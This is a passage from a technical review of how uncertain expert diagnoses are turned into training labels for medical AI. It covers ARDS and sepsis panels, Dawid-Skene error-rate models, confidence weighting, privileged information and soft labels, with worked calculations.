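Morales and colleagues emphasise that the program missed fewer cases than the second physician. But the program also raised four times as many false alarms, so the second physician agreed with the first more often overall than the program did. With only 31 positive patients, the program's true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 79% to 98%. The researchers also chose the 100 stays to balance the program's positive and negative calls, so its sensitivity might differ in an ordinary group of patients.

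The Boston results suggest that applying a rule consistently does not make its labels correct. The researchers set the first classifier's cutoff at a probability of 50%, and the program labelled 41 patients positive. With a cutoff of about 87%, it would have labelled 32 positive and matched the critical care physician in 91 cases. Either cutoff can be applied consistently, but the two give different labels to nine patients. The researchers also had to settle details that the Berlin definition leaves open, such as the 48-hour window. Under the definition, a doctor judges whether heart failure explains the fluid, but the program skips this judgment for anyone with pneumonia or another trigger.

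A larger problem is that the program and the physicians all relied on a single radiologist's report of each Boston X-ray, without the image itself. If the radiologist misread an X-ray, the program and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a different radiologist's reading "could completely change the results". The program removes variation in how people apply the criteria to a report, but the main source of disagreement about ARDS was different readings of the chest images.

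### Tests that developers validated against a panel

Developers of blood tests for infection face the same difficulty, and regulators have accepted expert panels as the solution. Laboratory cultures that grow bacteria from the patient's blood are an imperfect substitute for a panel's judgment. Balk, Esper and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of SeptiCyte RAPID to Discriminate Sepsis from Non-Infectious Systemic Inflammation*, point out that cultures take too long and are negative in many patients whom doctors later judge to have had sepsis. Cultures can also be falsely positive, and the panel in their study decided that one patient's positive culture was probably contaminated.

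SeptiCyte RAPID is a test that measures the activity of two immune genes. Three physicians who had not treated the patients reviewed the records of 419 people in intensive care and labeled each case as sepsis, inflammation without infection, or "indeterminate". They could not classify 41 patients (9.8%), so a second review forced a choice between the first two labels for each of them. The test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on whether the researchers counted unanimous cases, majority decisions or everyone. The labels also depended on the definition of sepsis, since 16 patients met the definition the panel used but not a newer one.

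Liesenfeld and colleagues studied TriVerity, a test that measures 29 immune genes and gives separate scores for bacterial and viral infection. In 22 emergency departments, two physicians reviewed each patient and answered "yes", "probable", "unlikely" or "no" for each type of infection. A senior physician settled their disagreements. Of the 1,222 patients, 729 had a definite "yes" or "no". The other 493, or 40%, had a "probable" or "unlikely".

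Ljubomir Buturovic, who worked on TriVerity's algorithms, said in an interview (*Only as Good as Human Consensus*, Digital Health and Patient Safety Platform) that even a test with a perfect AUROC in such a study would be "only as good as human consensus, not perfect". Buturovic would not want perfect agreement, because a test that always matched the panel would add nothing to the doctors' judgement. Buturovic hopes that the test is right in some of the cases where it and the panel disagree. The study cannot show whether it is, because every disagreement counts as the test's mistake. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* makes the same point about diagnostic research in general, which can usually measure only how well a test agrees with its reference standard.

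A panel can also agree for bad reasons. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* warns that clinicians who can see earlier diagnoses may be swayed by them. In *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, the three outside experts could see the diagnosis that the hospital's own investigators had agreed on. The researchers regarded this as a strength, because the panel could draw on all the earlier judgements. But seeing the earlier diagnosis also makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three fully independent experts.

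### Two objections and the replies

Critics object that a consensus hides doubt without removing it. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, for example, five clinicians discussed 110 photographs and had to reach a unanimous diagnosis for each. The researchers did not keep the individual ratings, so nobody can now find out which photographs the clinicians disagreed about.

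Settling each case on one label hides doubt, which can distort a study's results. In *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, Jenniskens gives an example of 1,000 people, 400 of whom have a disease. A new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The panel has to judge the new test using two other tests, one right 80% of the time and the other 90%, with independent errors.

Suppose the panel always picks the more likely answer, so it follows the better of its two tests when they conflict. For 120 people, the better test is positive and the weaker one is negative, which gives them only a 60% chance of having the disease. The panel labels them all positive, including 48 who are healthy. In total, it labels 420 people positive, 60 of them wrongly, and misses 40 who are ill. Judged against these labels, the new test is positive for 300 of the 420 positives (71%) and negative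 for 440 of the 580 negatives (76%), so it looks clearly worse than it is. In the simulations in *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), the size and direction of the error depended on how common the disease was and how accurate all the tests were. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction.

Defenders of consensus can reply that a panel can still record its doubts. Hagens and colleagues, for instance, kept "likely ARDS" separate from "ARDS". Bertens and colleagues recommend recording how certain the panel was, and showing it some cases again to see whether it reaches the same answer. This is good advice and takes little extra work, but it only helps if developers don't then code both "ARDS" and "likely ARDS" as 1.

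The other objection is that leaving out disputed cases changes the population. A later analysis of the SeptiCyte patients, *Likelihood of blood culture positivity using SeptiCyte RAPID*, excluded the 41 indeterminate ones. TriVerity's main accuracy figures cover only the 729 patients with a definite answer and leave out the other 493, although emergency department doctors presumably need the most help with patients like these.

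The usual approach is to assign every patient a label, even when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID* did this for all 419 patients. Liesenfeld and colleagues did it in a second analysis, reported alongside their main one. With all 1,222 patients included, TriVerity's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 for bacterial infection and from 0.91 to 0.83 for viral infection.

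Forcing a label on each uncertain case keeps every patient in the evaluation, but it leaves the lower AUROC hard to interpret. Liesenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to possible mistakes in the forced labels. Buturovic, a co-author, says in the interview that cases that are harder for people are also harder for the test. Both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need to know how often the adjudicators were wrong about the uncertain patients, and the forced labels don't contain that information.

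## The second view: treat labels as fallible readings of a hidden truth

Developers who take the second view try to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. If they knew how often each physician makes each kind of mistake, they could use any set of ratings to calculate how likely the patient is to have ARDS.

Researchers would normally measure a physician's error rate against the truth, which they don't have here. Walter and Irwig warn that using the most senior physician's answers instead biases the estimated error rates of the other physicians. Whenever the senior physician is wrong and a junior colleague is right, researchers count the colleague's correct answer as a mistake.

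### Estimating error rates without the truth

Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with errors in patient records. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their model's parameters are the prevalence $\pi$ and, for each rater $j$, a sensitivity $s_j$ and a specificity $c_j$. The model assumes that raters err independently given the true diagnosis. Among patients who have ARDS, for example, one rater's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

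Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if rater $j$ calls patient $i$ positive and 0 if not. The probability $q_i$ that the patient has ARDS is then

$$q_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i}, \qquad a_i = \pi \prod_j s_j^{\,r_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-r_{ij}}, \qquad b_i = (1-\pi)\prod_j (1-c_j)^{r_{ij}}\,c_j^{\,1-r_{ij}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the chance that a patient has ARDS and gets exactly these votes, and $b_i$ is the chance that a patient does not have ARDS and gets the same votes. With more than two possible diagnoses, each rater instead has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true diagnosis.

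Nobody knows $\pi$, $s_j$ or $c_j$ at the start. Dawid and Skene estimated them with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between guessing the truth and guessing the error rates:

1. Start with a rough guess for each $q_i$, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and calculate the error rates. The prevalence is the average of the $q_i$. A rater's sensitivity is $\sum_i q_i r_{ij} / \sum_i q_i$, the share of the probable ARDS cases that the rater called positive. The specificity is the equivalent share for patients who probably don't have it.
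3. Put the new error rates into the formula above to get a better $q_i$ for each patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In a hypothetical example, three physicians read the same 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show ARDS. Two are right 90% of the time, and the third is right 60% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. On some X-rays, the two good physicians disagree and the weak one says "yes". A majority vote labels these X-rays positive, but the good physicians' votes cancel out, so the label depends on the weak physician alone.

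EM, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", corrects this by using the physicians' disagreements to estimate how accurate each one is. The weak physician disagrees with the majority more often, so after one pass EM estimates that physician's sensitivity at 70% and the others' at 88%. The probability of ARDS for the disputed X-rays drops from 1 to 0.62. It falls to 0.55 after another pass and eventually settles at 0.39, the true share of these X-rays that show ARDS.

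The Dawid-Skene model's advantage over majority voting can be large when raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated annotators, with three labels for each item. When the annotators' error rates differed between the two categories, the Dawid-Skene model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. The model estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, so unlike a majority vote, it can allow for a rater who rarely misses a positive but often raises false alarms.

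The model also suits datasets like the Michigan X-rays, where only a few of the 14 physicians read each image. According to the user guide for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, the model is fairly easy to extend to cases that not every rater has seen. But some of the cases need readings from at least three raters. Two raters can produce four patterns of votes, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity). Three raters give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

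### What two votes out of three are worth

The X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4 had two votes for ARDS and one against. Suppose that 30% of X-rays show ARDS, and that each physician has a sensitivity of 0.727 and a specificity of 0.838. Two such physicians would have a kappa of about 0.30, a little below the Michigan average. Then

$$a = 0.30 \times 0.727^2 \times 0.273 = 0.0433, \qquad b = 0.70 \times 0.162^2 \times 0.838 = 0.0154,$$

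and the probability of ARDS is 0.0433 / (0.0433 + 0.0154), or about 0.74. The same calculation for the other possible votes gives the following.

| Votes for ARDS | Vote share | Probability of ARDS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The probability that an X-ray shows ARDS differs from the share of physicians who voted for it. If only one of three physicians votes for ARDS, that vote is probably a false alarm, since most X-rays don't show ARDS and the other two physicians disagree. The probability also depends on how common ARDS is where the X-ray was taken. In a hospital where only 10% of X-rays show ARDS, two votes out of three would mean a probability of 0.42, so the most likely label would change from positive to negative.

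This version of the model uses only votes, so it would treat ratings of 8, 8 and 1 the same as 6, 5 and 4. Researchers could model all eight grades instead, but they would have to estimate 14 numbers for each physician rather than two.

### When raters make the same mistake

The figure of 0.74 is right only if the three physicians err independently. Suppose the two who said "yes" trained together and share some habits. In 30% of cases, one repeats the other's answer, and in the rest they judge independently. Each still has a sensitivity of 0.727 and a specificity of 0.838, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the shared habits. But their agreement is weaker evidence, and the probability of ARDS falls to 0.55. If they always gave the same answer, their two votes would count as one "yes" against the third physician's "no", and the probability would be 0.39.

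A unanimous panel can mislead in the same way. Three independent votes for ARDS give a 0.97 probability of ARDS. If the three physicians always give the same answer, their votes provide no more information than one vote, and the probability is 0.66.

ARDS raters are likely to make the same errors, partly because they all look at the same image, which may not show the disease. Another common reason, described in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, is that every test may be less sensitive in milder disease. If ARDS is a continuous spectrum, as the study of 738 patients suggested, this problem is hard to avoid, because physicians will mostly agree about severe cases and often miss the same mild ones, even though the model puts both in the same group.

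Researchers can add terms to the model for pairs of raters who tend to agree. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested this on simulated data based on real tests for HIV, tuberculosis and other infections. When they specified which tests were linked, the estimates were substantially better than those of a model that assumed independence. Researchers often don't know which tests or raters are linked, however, and Okkaoglu and colleagues cite evidence that the usual statistical checks don't reliably identify the links. They also tried including a term for every pair and shrinking the unimportant ones towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the links existed only among patients with the disease, but the fitting often failed when the pattern was more complex.

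With only three raters per case, we cannot tell from the votes whether the raters are independent. The basic model has as many unknowns as the votes provide numbers to estimate them, so it can usually fit the votes perfectly even if the raters are not independent.

Adding raters doesn't necessarily help either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied panels of language models that grade other models' answers and share many of the same flaws. They give an example with three raters in which a method that assumes raters err independently is almost certain of the wrong label, even though it has each rater's error rates exactly right. They also prove that such a method can keep making a fixed share of errors however many raters are added, even when every rater is better than chance. The raters sometimes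 all choose the wrong answer together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Physicians probably don't share flaws to that extent, but the errors they do share can mislead the method in the same way.

### Whether the estimated probabilities are calibrated

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of several hidden-truth models in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. They compared the models' probabilities with reference answers on 39 human-labelled datasets, for tasks such as sorting images and spotting toxic comments. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

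The Dawid-Skene model was overconfident, with an average error of 13.6 percentage points. The vote share, used as a probability, had an average error of 12.0 points, but it was underconfident because a majority is usually more accurate than its members. If 100 independent raters are each right 80% of the time, the vote share will be about 80%, but the majority will almost always be right.

Singer and colleagues also prove that combining votes with the formula above gives perfectly calibrated probabilities if the model is true and its error rates are correct. The overconfidence must therefore come from wrong assumptions, such as independence, or from poorly estimated error rates. Poor estimation seems to be part of the cause, because the Dawid-Skene error was only 5.4 points on the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels per item. The Michigan X-rays had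 only two to four ratings each, so the error is likely to be larger for them.

A correction called temperature scaling reduced the Dawid-Skene error on the 39 datasets from 13.6 to 5.9 points. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With $T = 2$, for example, 0.74 becomes 0.63 and 0.97 becomes about 0.85. But researchers need cases with known answers to choose $T$. For ARDS, they would have to use a panel's labels as the known answers, and the corrected probabilities would then match the panel's opinion, which may be wrong.

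### Weighting cases by the physicians' confidence

The Michigan physicians also recorded how sure they were, so developers can give doubtful labels less influence without estimating anyone's error rate. Reamaroon and co-workers introduced this approach for ARDS in 2019, using a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM looks for the boundary that separates positive training cases from negative ones by the widest margin. Because real cases overlap, it allows some to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a cost. In the weighted version, the program minimises

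$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i v_i\, \xi_i.$$

The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary, and a smaller $w$ means a wider margin. $\xi_i$ measures how far case $i$ is on the wrong side of its margin, and $C$ sets the overall penalty for such errors. The instance weight $v_i$ adjusts that penalty for each case, so a weight of 0.4 reduces it to 40% of its usual value. The label stays at yes or no, whereas a soft label would change the target the model is trained to predict.

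Sabeti and colleagues used the same idea in their 2021 study of 485 patients. They calculated the weight from the reviewers' average rating on the eight-point scale:

$$v = (\lvert \text{rating} - 4.5 \rvert - 3) \times 0.2 + 0.9.$$

A rating of 1 or 8 gets a weight of 1, a 2 or 7 gets 0.8, a 3 or 6 gets 0.6, and a 4 or 5 gets 0.4. A patient whom three reviewers rated 6, 5 and 4 counts as positive with a weight of 0.4.

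The researchers chose these constants by hand, and it isn't obvious that they are right. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $e$, and the loss is 1 whenever the model's prediction differs from the truth. The expected loss is $e$ if the model agrees with the label and $1-e$ if it disagrees. Agreeing therefore reduces the expected loss by $1-2e$, which gives a rough weight for the label. Labels that are wrong 30% of the time would get a weight of 0.4, and labels that are never wrong would get a weight of 1. But in the study of 205 patients, at least one other reviewer rejected 28% of the diagnoses that a clinician had made with high confidence, so a weight of 1 is probably too high for many of these.

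Averaging the ratings first also loses information about how much the physicians disagree. Ratings of 8, 8 and 1 have the same mean as 6, 6 and 5, so both sets get a weight of 0.53. Yet in the first set two confident physicians disagree with an equally confident third, while in the second all three lean mildly the same way.

### Using X-ray ratings only during training

Sabeti and colleagues also wanted to use what physicians had seen on the X-rays. Their model had to work from 25 clinical variables alone, because a patient may not have had an X-ray when ARDS begins. But most of the past patients had X-rays that physicians had rated. Machine-learning researchers call information that is available when a model is trained but not when it is used "privileged information", and compare it to a teacher's explanations, which help a student learn but are not available in the exam.

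In an SVM, privileged information helps to predict $\xi_i$, the amount by which each training case falls short of the margin. If the X-ray ratings show that a case is hard, the SVM can accept an error on it instead of bending the boundary to fit it. The standard method needs this information for every training case, so the researchers adapted it to work when some ratings are missing. Dropping patients without X-rays would have left an unrepresentative sample, because doctors tend to order X-rays for people who already look ill.

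They trained the models on 323 patients and tested them on the other 162. The table shows the results for four versions of the SVM, all using the same clinical variables.

| Additional information in training | Test AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 76.6% | 90.3% |
| Physicians' confidence | 85.2% | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| X-ray ratings | 85.8% | 82.2% | 89.3% |
| Both | 87.0% | 85.4% | 88.6% |

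Each kind of information seems to help, and using both seems to help most. In an earlier conference paper, *Detection of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome by Incorporation of Label Uncertainty*, the same group also applied the weights to only some of the training rows. The AUROC rose from 85.8% to 86.1% when they weighted only the 344 rows without X-ray ratings, and to 86.7% when they weighted only the 4,317 rows with ratings. We would expect this pattern if the weights were useful, although the differences are small.

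The full version also beat several neural networks, the best of which reached 85.4%. But the networks had neither the confidence ratings nor the X-ray ratings, so this comparison doesn't show that an SVM is the better choice. How the researchers added the X-ray ratings also mattered. An older formulation, which Vladimir Vapnik had suggested but not developed, reached 82.6%, slightly worse than the plain SVM.

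The improvement may be smaller than it looks, for several reasons. Apart from rounding, each AUROC in the table equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity beside it, as happens when researchers calculate the AUROC from a model's yes-or-no answers instead of its graded scores. The figures therefore describe each model at a single cutoff and don't show how well it ranks patients. A plain SVM with a lower cutoff would also have found more cases and raised more false alarms, and its average of sensitivity and specificity might have improved too.

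The full version's higher sensitivity came with more false alarms and lower overall accuracy, which fell from 89.3% with the plain SVM to 88.4%. The reported accuracies imply that about 8% of the 9,362 test rows were positive, which would mean that the full version detected roughly 65 more positive rows than the plain SVM and raised roughly 145 more false alarms. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a condition that doctors often miss.

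The researchers reported that the gain was highly significant, using McNemar's test, which compares two models on the cases where only one of them is right. They applied it only to positive rows, so the full version's additional false alarms could not count against it. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but a patient who has ARDS for three days contributes 36 similar two-hour rows. A gain of 65 rows could therefore come from a few patients. Sabeti and colleagues thinned out the training rows because of this dependence, but they kept every row in the test set.

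All the results also come from a single split of the patients into training and test groups. With only 162 test patients, a different split could easily have changed the AUROC by a few points, as much as the whole improvement. Repeating the experiment over many random splits would show how stable the ranking of the four versions is.

Even a stable gain would not test the main claim of the second view, because the test labels came from the same kind of expert review as the training labels. A model that learns from physicians' confidence and their readings of X-rays might get better at predicting physicians' decisions without getting better at recognising ARDS. To tell these apart, researchers would need test cases with stronger evidence, such as a CT scan for every patient.

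### Neural networks that learn from each rater

A neural network that reads X-rays can estimate the hidden truth from the image as well as from the ratings. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) describes a network that learns a confusion matrix for each rater while it learns to classify images. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the network looks at image $x$ and estimates the probability $p(x)$ that the condition is present. It then predicts how rater $j$ will answer:

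$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ says yes}) = s_j\,p(x) + (1-c_j)\,(1-p(x)).$$

Training compares this prediction with the rater's label. With the error rates used earlier, 67% of physicians should say "yes" to an image with $p(x) = 0.9$ (0.727 × 0.9 + 0.162 × 0.1). The network can therefore give ARDS a probability of 90% and still fit a two-to-one vote. After training, developers discard the confusion matrices and use only $p(x)$.

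Many combinations of $p(x)$ and error rates predict the same answers, so the method adds a penalty that favours explanations in which the raters make more mistakes. Without it, the network could learn to reproduce the raters' errors in $p(x)$ and treat the raters as nearly perfect. The method did better than EM-based methods in its developers' tests, and it can work with only one label per image. However, it assumes that a rater is equally likely to err on every image with the same true label. This assumption fails on difficult images, which the developers acknowledge account for most disagreement.

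Gao and colleagues compared this method with a different kind of network on the Michigan X-rays. Their network builds on an earlier design called TRAM ("transfer and marginalise") and uses the physicians' ratings as privileged information, meaning information available only during training. A shared part turns the X-ray into a list of numbers and passes them to two branches, a training-only branch that also receives the ratings and an ordinary branch that doesn't. Only errors in the training-only branch can change the shared part. The hope is that this branch will use the ratings to account for odd labels, so that the shared part doesn't have to explain them from the image. The training-only branch is dropped after training, so the network needs no ratings in use.

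The researchers tried three ways of encoding the ratings. Suppose physicians 2, 7 and 11 rate an X-ray 6, 5 and 4.

- Score encoding counts how often each grade appears, so it records one 4, one 5 and one 6.
- Separate encoding adds a list of who took part (2, 7 and 11), but not who gave which grade.
- Combined encoding has a slot for each of the 14 physicians and puts the 6 in slot 2, the 5 in slot 7 and the 4 in slot 11.

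The ratings almost determine the label, since the label comes from their average. The training-only branch could then ignore the X-ray, and the shared part would learn little. Gao and colleagues therefore supplied the ratings only for uncertain images and used zeros for the rest. They also trained the training-only branch to predict the average rating, rounded to a whole number, instead of a yes-or-no label.

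Their measure of uncertainty for an image with $k$ ratings $S_1, \dots, S_k$ was

$$D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(3.5 - \lvert S_i - 4.5 \rvert\right) + \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The first part is 0 if every physician is fully confident and 3 if they all find the image equivocal. The second part grows as they disagree. For ratings of 6, 5 and 4, $D$ is 2.67 + 0.82, or about 3.5, well above the cutoff of 2 that the researchers used.

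But a single number cannot show why an image is uncertain. Ratings of 4 and 5 and ratings of 1 and 8 both give a $D$ of 3.5, but the first pair suggests an unclear image, while the second suggests a slip or a difference in criteria.

The researchers trained on 2,050 X-rays from patients admitted in 2016 and tested on 1,005 from patients admitted in 2017. All the models started from the same network, which others had already trained on public collections of chest X-rays. In the simplest baseline, linear probing, the researchers kept that network fixed and trained only a final layer. In fine-tuning, they trained the whole network on the average-rating labels. The table gives AUROCs for all the test images, and separately for those with $D$ below 2 and $D$ of 2 or more.

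| Model | All images (1,005) | Clear images (477) | Uncertain images (528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.850 | 0.958 | 0.724 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.731 |
| Confusion matrix for each rater | 0.871 | 0.965 | 0.748 |
| Gao and colleagues' network, score encoding | 0.873 | 0.973 | 0.737 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.850 for the new network, but its detailed results give 0.873 and show 0.850 as the figure for linear probing.

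Both methods that use individual ratings did slightly better than fine-tuning. Their overall AUROCs differed by only 0.002, which is small compared with the new network's standard deviation of about 0.010 across three trained models. The new network did better on clear images, and the confusion-matrix network did better on uncertain ones. The original TRAM design, without Gao and colleagues' changes, reached an AUROC of at most 0.846, which was worse than fine-tuning.

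It is also unclear how much of the new network's gain over fine-tuning came from the ratings. When the researchers raised the cutoff for $D$ to 4, no image qualified, so the training-only branch received no ratings. The network still beat fine-tuning, so some of the gain must be due to the design. Gao and colleagues suggest that the additional branch has more capacity to learn, and that the two-branch design reduces overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training cases. The ratings probably helped somewhat, because raising the cutoff from 0 improved the results at first and then worsened them.

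Including which physician gave each rating did not improve the new network either. Combined encoding, the only version that included this information, had the lowest AUROC of the three, at 0.868, although the differences were again within the normal variation. This is a little surprising if some physicians are much more reliable than others. The confusion-matrix network also uses each physician's identity and has a practical advantage over the new network, because it shows which physicians tend to disagree with its estimate of the truth.

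Gao and colleagues trust the results for clear images more, because those labels are more likely to be correct. They also chose every model's settings using only images with a $D$ of 2 or less, which may have favoured models that do well on clear images. But the methods are meant for uncertain labels, and more than half of the test images were uncertain. On those images, a higher AUROC could mean that a model is better at recognising ARDS, or that it has learned to repeat the physicians' mistakes.

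## The third view: train on the spread of expert opinion

On the third view, physicians can disagree about an X-ray without anyone being wrong, because some images lie between a clear "yes" and a clear "no". The model should therefore learn how expert opinion divides on such images. Hidden-truth models, by contrast, treat every disagreement as a sign that at least one physician is wrong.

### Why disagreement can be informative

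Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people persistently disagree about an item, a classifier should be trained on the whole distribution of their answers. A classifier outputs a set of probabilities, but developers usually train it on a single answer per item, chosen by majority vote. The paper's examples, which are not medical, include an animal photo that could show a cat or a dog and a request that some people find polite and others don't.

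Suppose physicians checking X-rays for ARDS differ in how much haze they require before they call one positive, with cutoffs spread evenly from 20% to 60% of the lung. A quarter of them would call an X-ray with 30% haze positive, and three quarters would call one with 50% haze positive. The vote share is then a rough measure of how much haze there is, whereas a majority vote would only label the first X-ray 0 and the second 1.

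There is some evidence that real disagreements about ARDS are partly like this. In the study of 738 patients, the disputed cases fell between the agreed positives and the agreed negatives on most measures of illness. In the Poitiers study, many patients were positive under one minimum amount of haze but not under a higher one. Two careful physicians with different cutoffs would keep disagreeing about those patients no matter how often they looked.

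The word "persistently" matters in this argument because a careless error or a blurred image can also split the vote. The vote share doesn't distinguish between these causes, but a doctor who learns that experts would split evenly has a reason to look further, whatever the cause.

Singh and colleagues argue that soft labels improve calibration because they are the correct target, at least where the experts' disagreement is legitimate. They think soft labels are more than a practical tool, which is how many people in machine learning see them. Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, cover soft labels alongside temperature scaling as a method for improving calibration.

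### What a soft label does during training

Let $q$ be the soft label for an X-ray and $p$ the model's prediction. A neural network doesn't produce $p$ directly. It produces a number $z$, called a logit, which can take any value, and converts it to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To see what training does, we need to know how the cross-entropy loss changes as $z$ changes:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = p - q.$$

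To lower the loss, training raises $z$ when the prediction $p$ is below the soft label $q$, where $p - q$ is negative, and lowers $z$ when $p$ is above $q$. The loss is lowest at $p = q$, and training can't get stuck at another low point because $p - q$ always increases with $z$.

With a hard label of 1, the gradient is $p - 1$. This is negative for every possible prediction, so training always pushes the model towards certainty.

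We can also split the loss into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{entropy of the label}} \;+\; \underbrace{q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy depends only on how divided the physicians are, so training can't reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the label, and it is zero only when they match. For a soft label of 0.67, the entropy is about 0.64, which is the minimum loss from the earlier example. A prediction of 0.99 adds a divergence of about 0.9.

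Singh and colleagues warn against swapping $p$ and $q$ in the divergence. They say that for a 60/30/10 split of opinion, the swapped version would be lowest if the model put all its probability on the most popular answer. This is wrong, because the swapped divergence would then be about 0.51, and it would be zero if the model matched the split. The two directions lead to different results only when the model cannot match the label.

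A network often can't match every label, because some X-rays it can't tell apart have different labels. The best it can do is predict the average label for each group of such X-rays.

This also means that developers don't need to calculate soft labels to get the benefit of them. They could enter each physician's vote as a separate training row with a hard label. An X-ray with two votes for ARDS and one against would become two rows labelled 1 and one row labelled 0, all with the same image. If $r_j$ is the vote of physician $j$ and there are $k$ physicians, the average gradient over these rows is

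$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p - r_j) = p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

which is the prediction minus the vote share. That is exactly the gradient for a soft label of 0.67. If the program instead picks one of the three votes at random each time it uses the image, the expected gradient is still the same, although individual steps are noisier. Developers do have to watch the number of votes, because an X-ray with four ratings would otherwise count twice as much as one with two.

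So the important choice is whether to keep the individual votes or collapse them into one answer. Even with a label from only one randomly chosen physician per X-ray, enough similar X-rays would train a model towards the rater distribution, which is the probability of each answer from a randomly chosen qualified physician. Majority votes take more work to produce but would not train the model towards that distribution.

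### How a majority vote changes the target

Suppose that each physician has a 0.7 probability of calling a certain kind of X-ray positive, independently of the others. If three physicians vote, the probability of a positive majority is

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784.$$

A model trained on many X-rays of this kind would learn to predict 0.784. With five physicians, it would learn to predict 0.837. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of X-ray.

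| Probability that one physician says "yes" | Majority of three says "yes" | Majority of five says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

As the panel grows, the vote share estimates the rater distribution more accurately, while the majority label moves further from it. With a very large panel, the majority label is 1 for every X-ray that more than half of physicians would call positive, whether the split is 51 to 49 or unanimous.

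Whether this is a drawback depends on why the physicians disagree. If all these X-rays show ARDS and each physician independently has a 30% chance of missing it, a majority of three gives the right answer 78.4% of the time instead of 70%. Supporters of a single label could fairly cite the same table in their favor. The majority vote distorts the target only if the model should learn the 0.7 itself.

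### Three possible values for the same X-ray

Developers can calculate a soft label for the X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4 in several ways. One is to use the vote share, which is 0.67.

They could also use the ratings themselves. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network with nine Michigan physicians on 414 chest X-rays. To put the network's output on the physicians' scale, they mapped probabilities from 0 to 1 linearly onto ratings from 1 to 8. The reverse mapping turns an average rating $m$ into $(m-1)/7$. Ratings of 6, 5 and 4 average 5, which gives 4/7, or 0.57.

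A hidden-truth model gave this X-ray a probability of 0.74. The three methods can differ much more on other sets of ratings.

| Ratings | Vote share | Rescaled average rating | Hidden-truth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 8, 8, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The vote share estimates what fraction of qualified physicians would call the X-ray positive if forced to choose. It doesn't measure how sure they are, so three physicians who all find the image equivocal but lean towards "yes" produce a label of 1.

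The rescaled rating estimates how strongly the average physician believes the X-ray shows ARDS. Rescaling treats the steps on the scale as equal, so a 6 becomes a 71% chance of ARDS. But the scale defines a 6 only by its place between "equivocal" and "confident", and the physicians may not have had a percentage in mind.

The hidden-truth model estimates the probability that the patient has ARDS, under the assumptions described earlier. Its estimate of 0.74 uses a sensitivity of 0.727 and a specificity of 0.838, the averages Farzaneh and colleagues found for the nine physicians. They judged each physician against the majority of the others, so even this estimate depends on physicians' opinions.

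On the third view, the vote share is the natural choice if there are enough votes. With only two or three votes, the rescaled rating is a reasonable substitute, because each rating carries more information than a vote.

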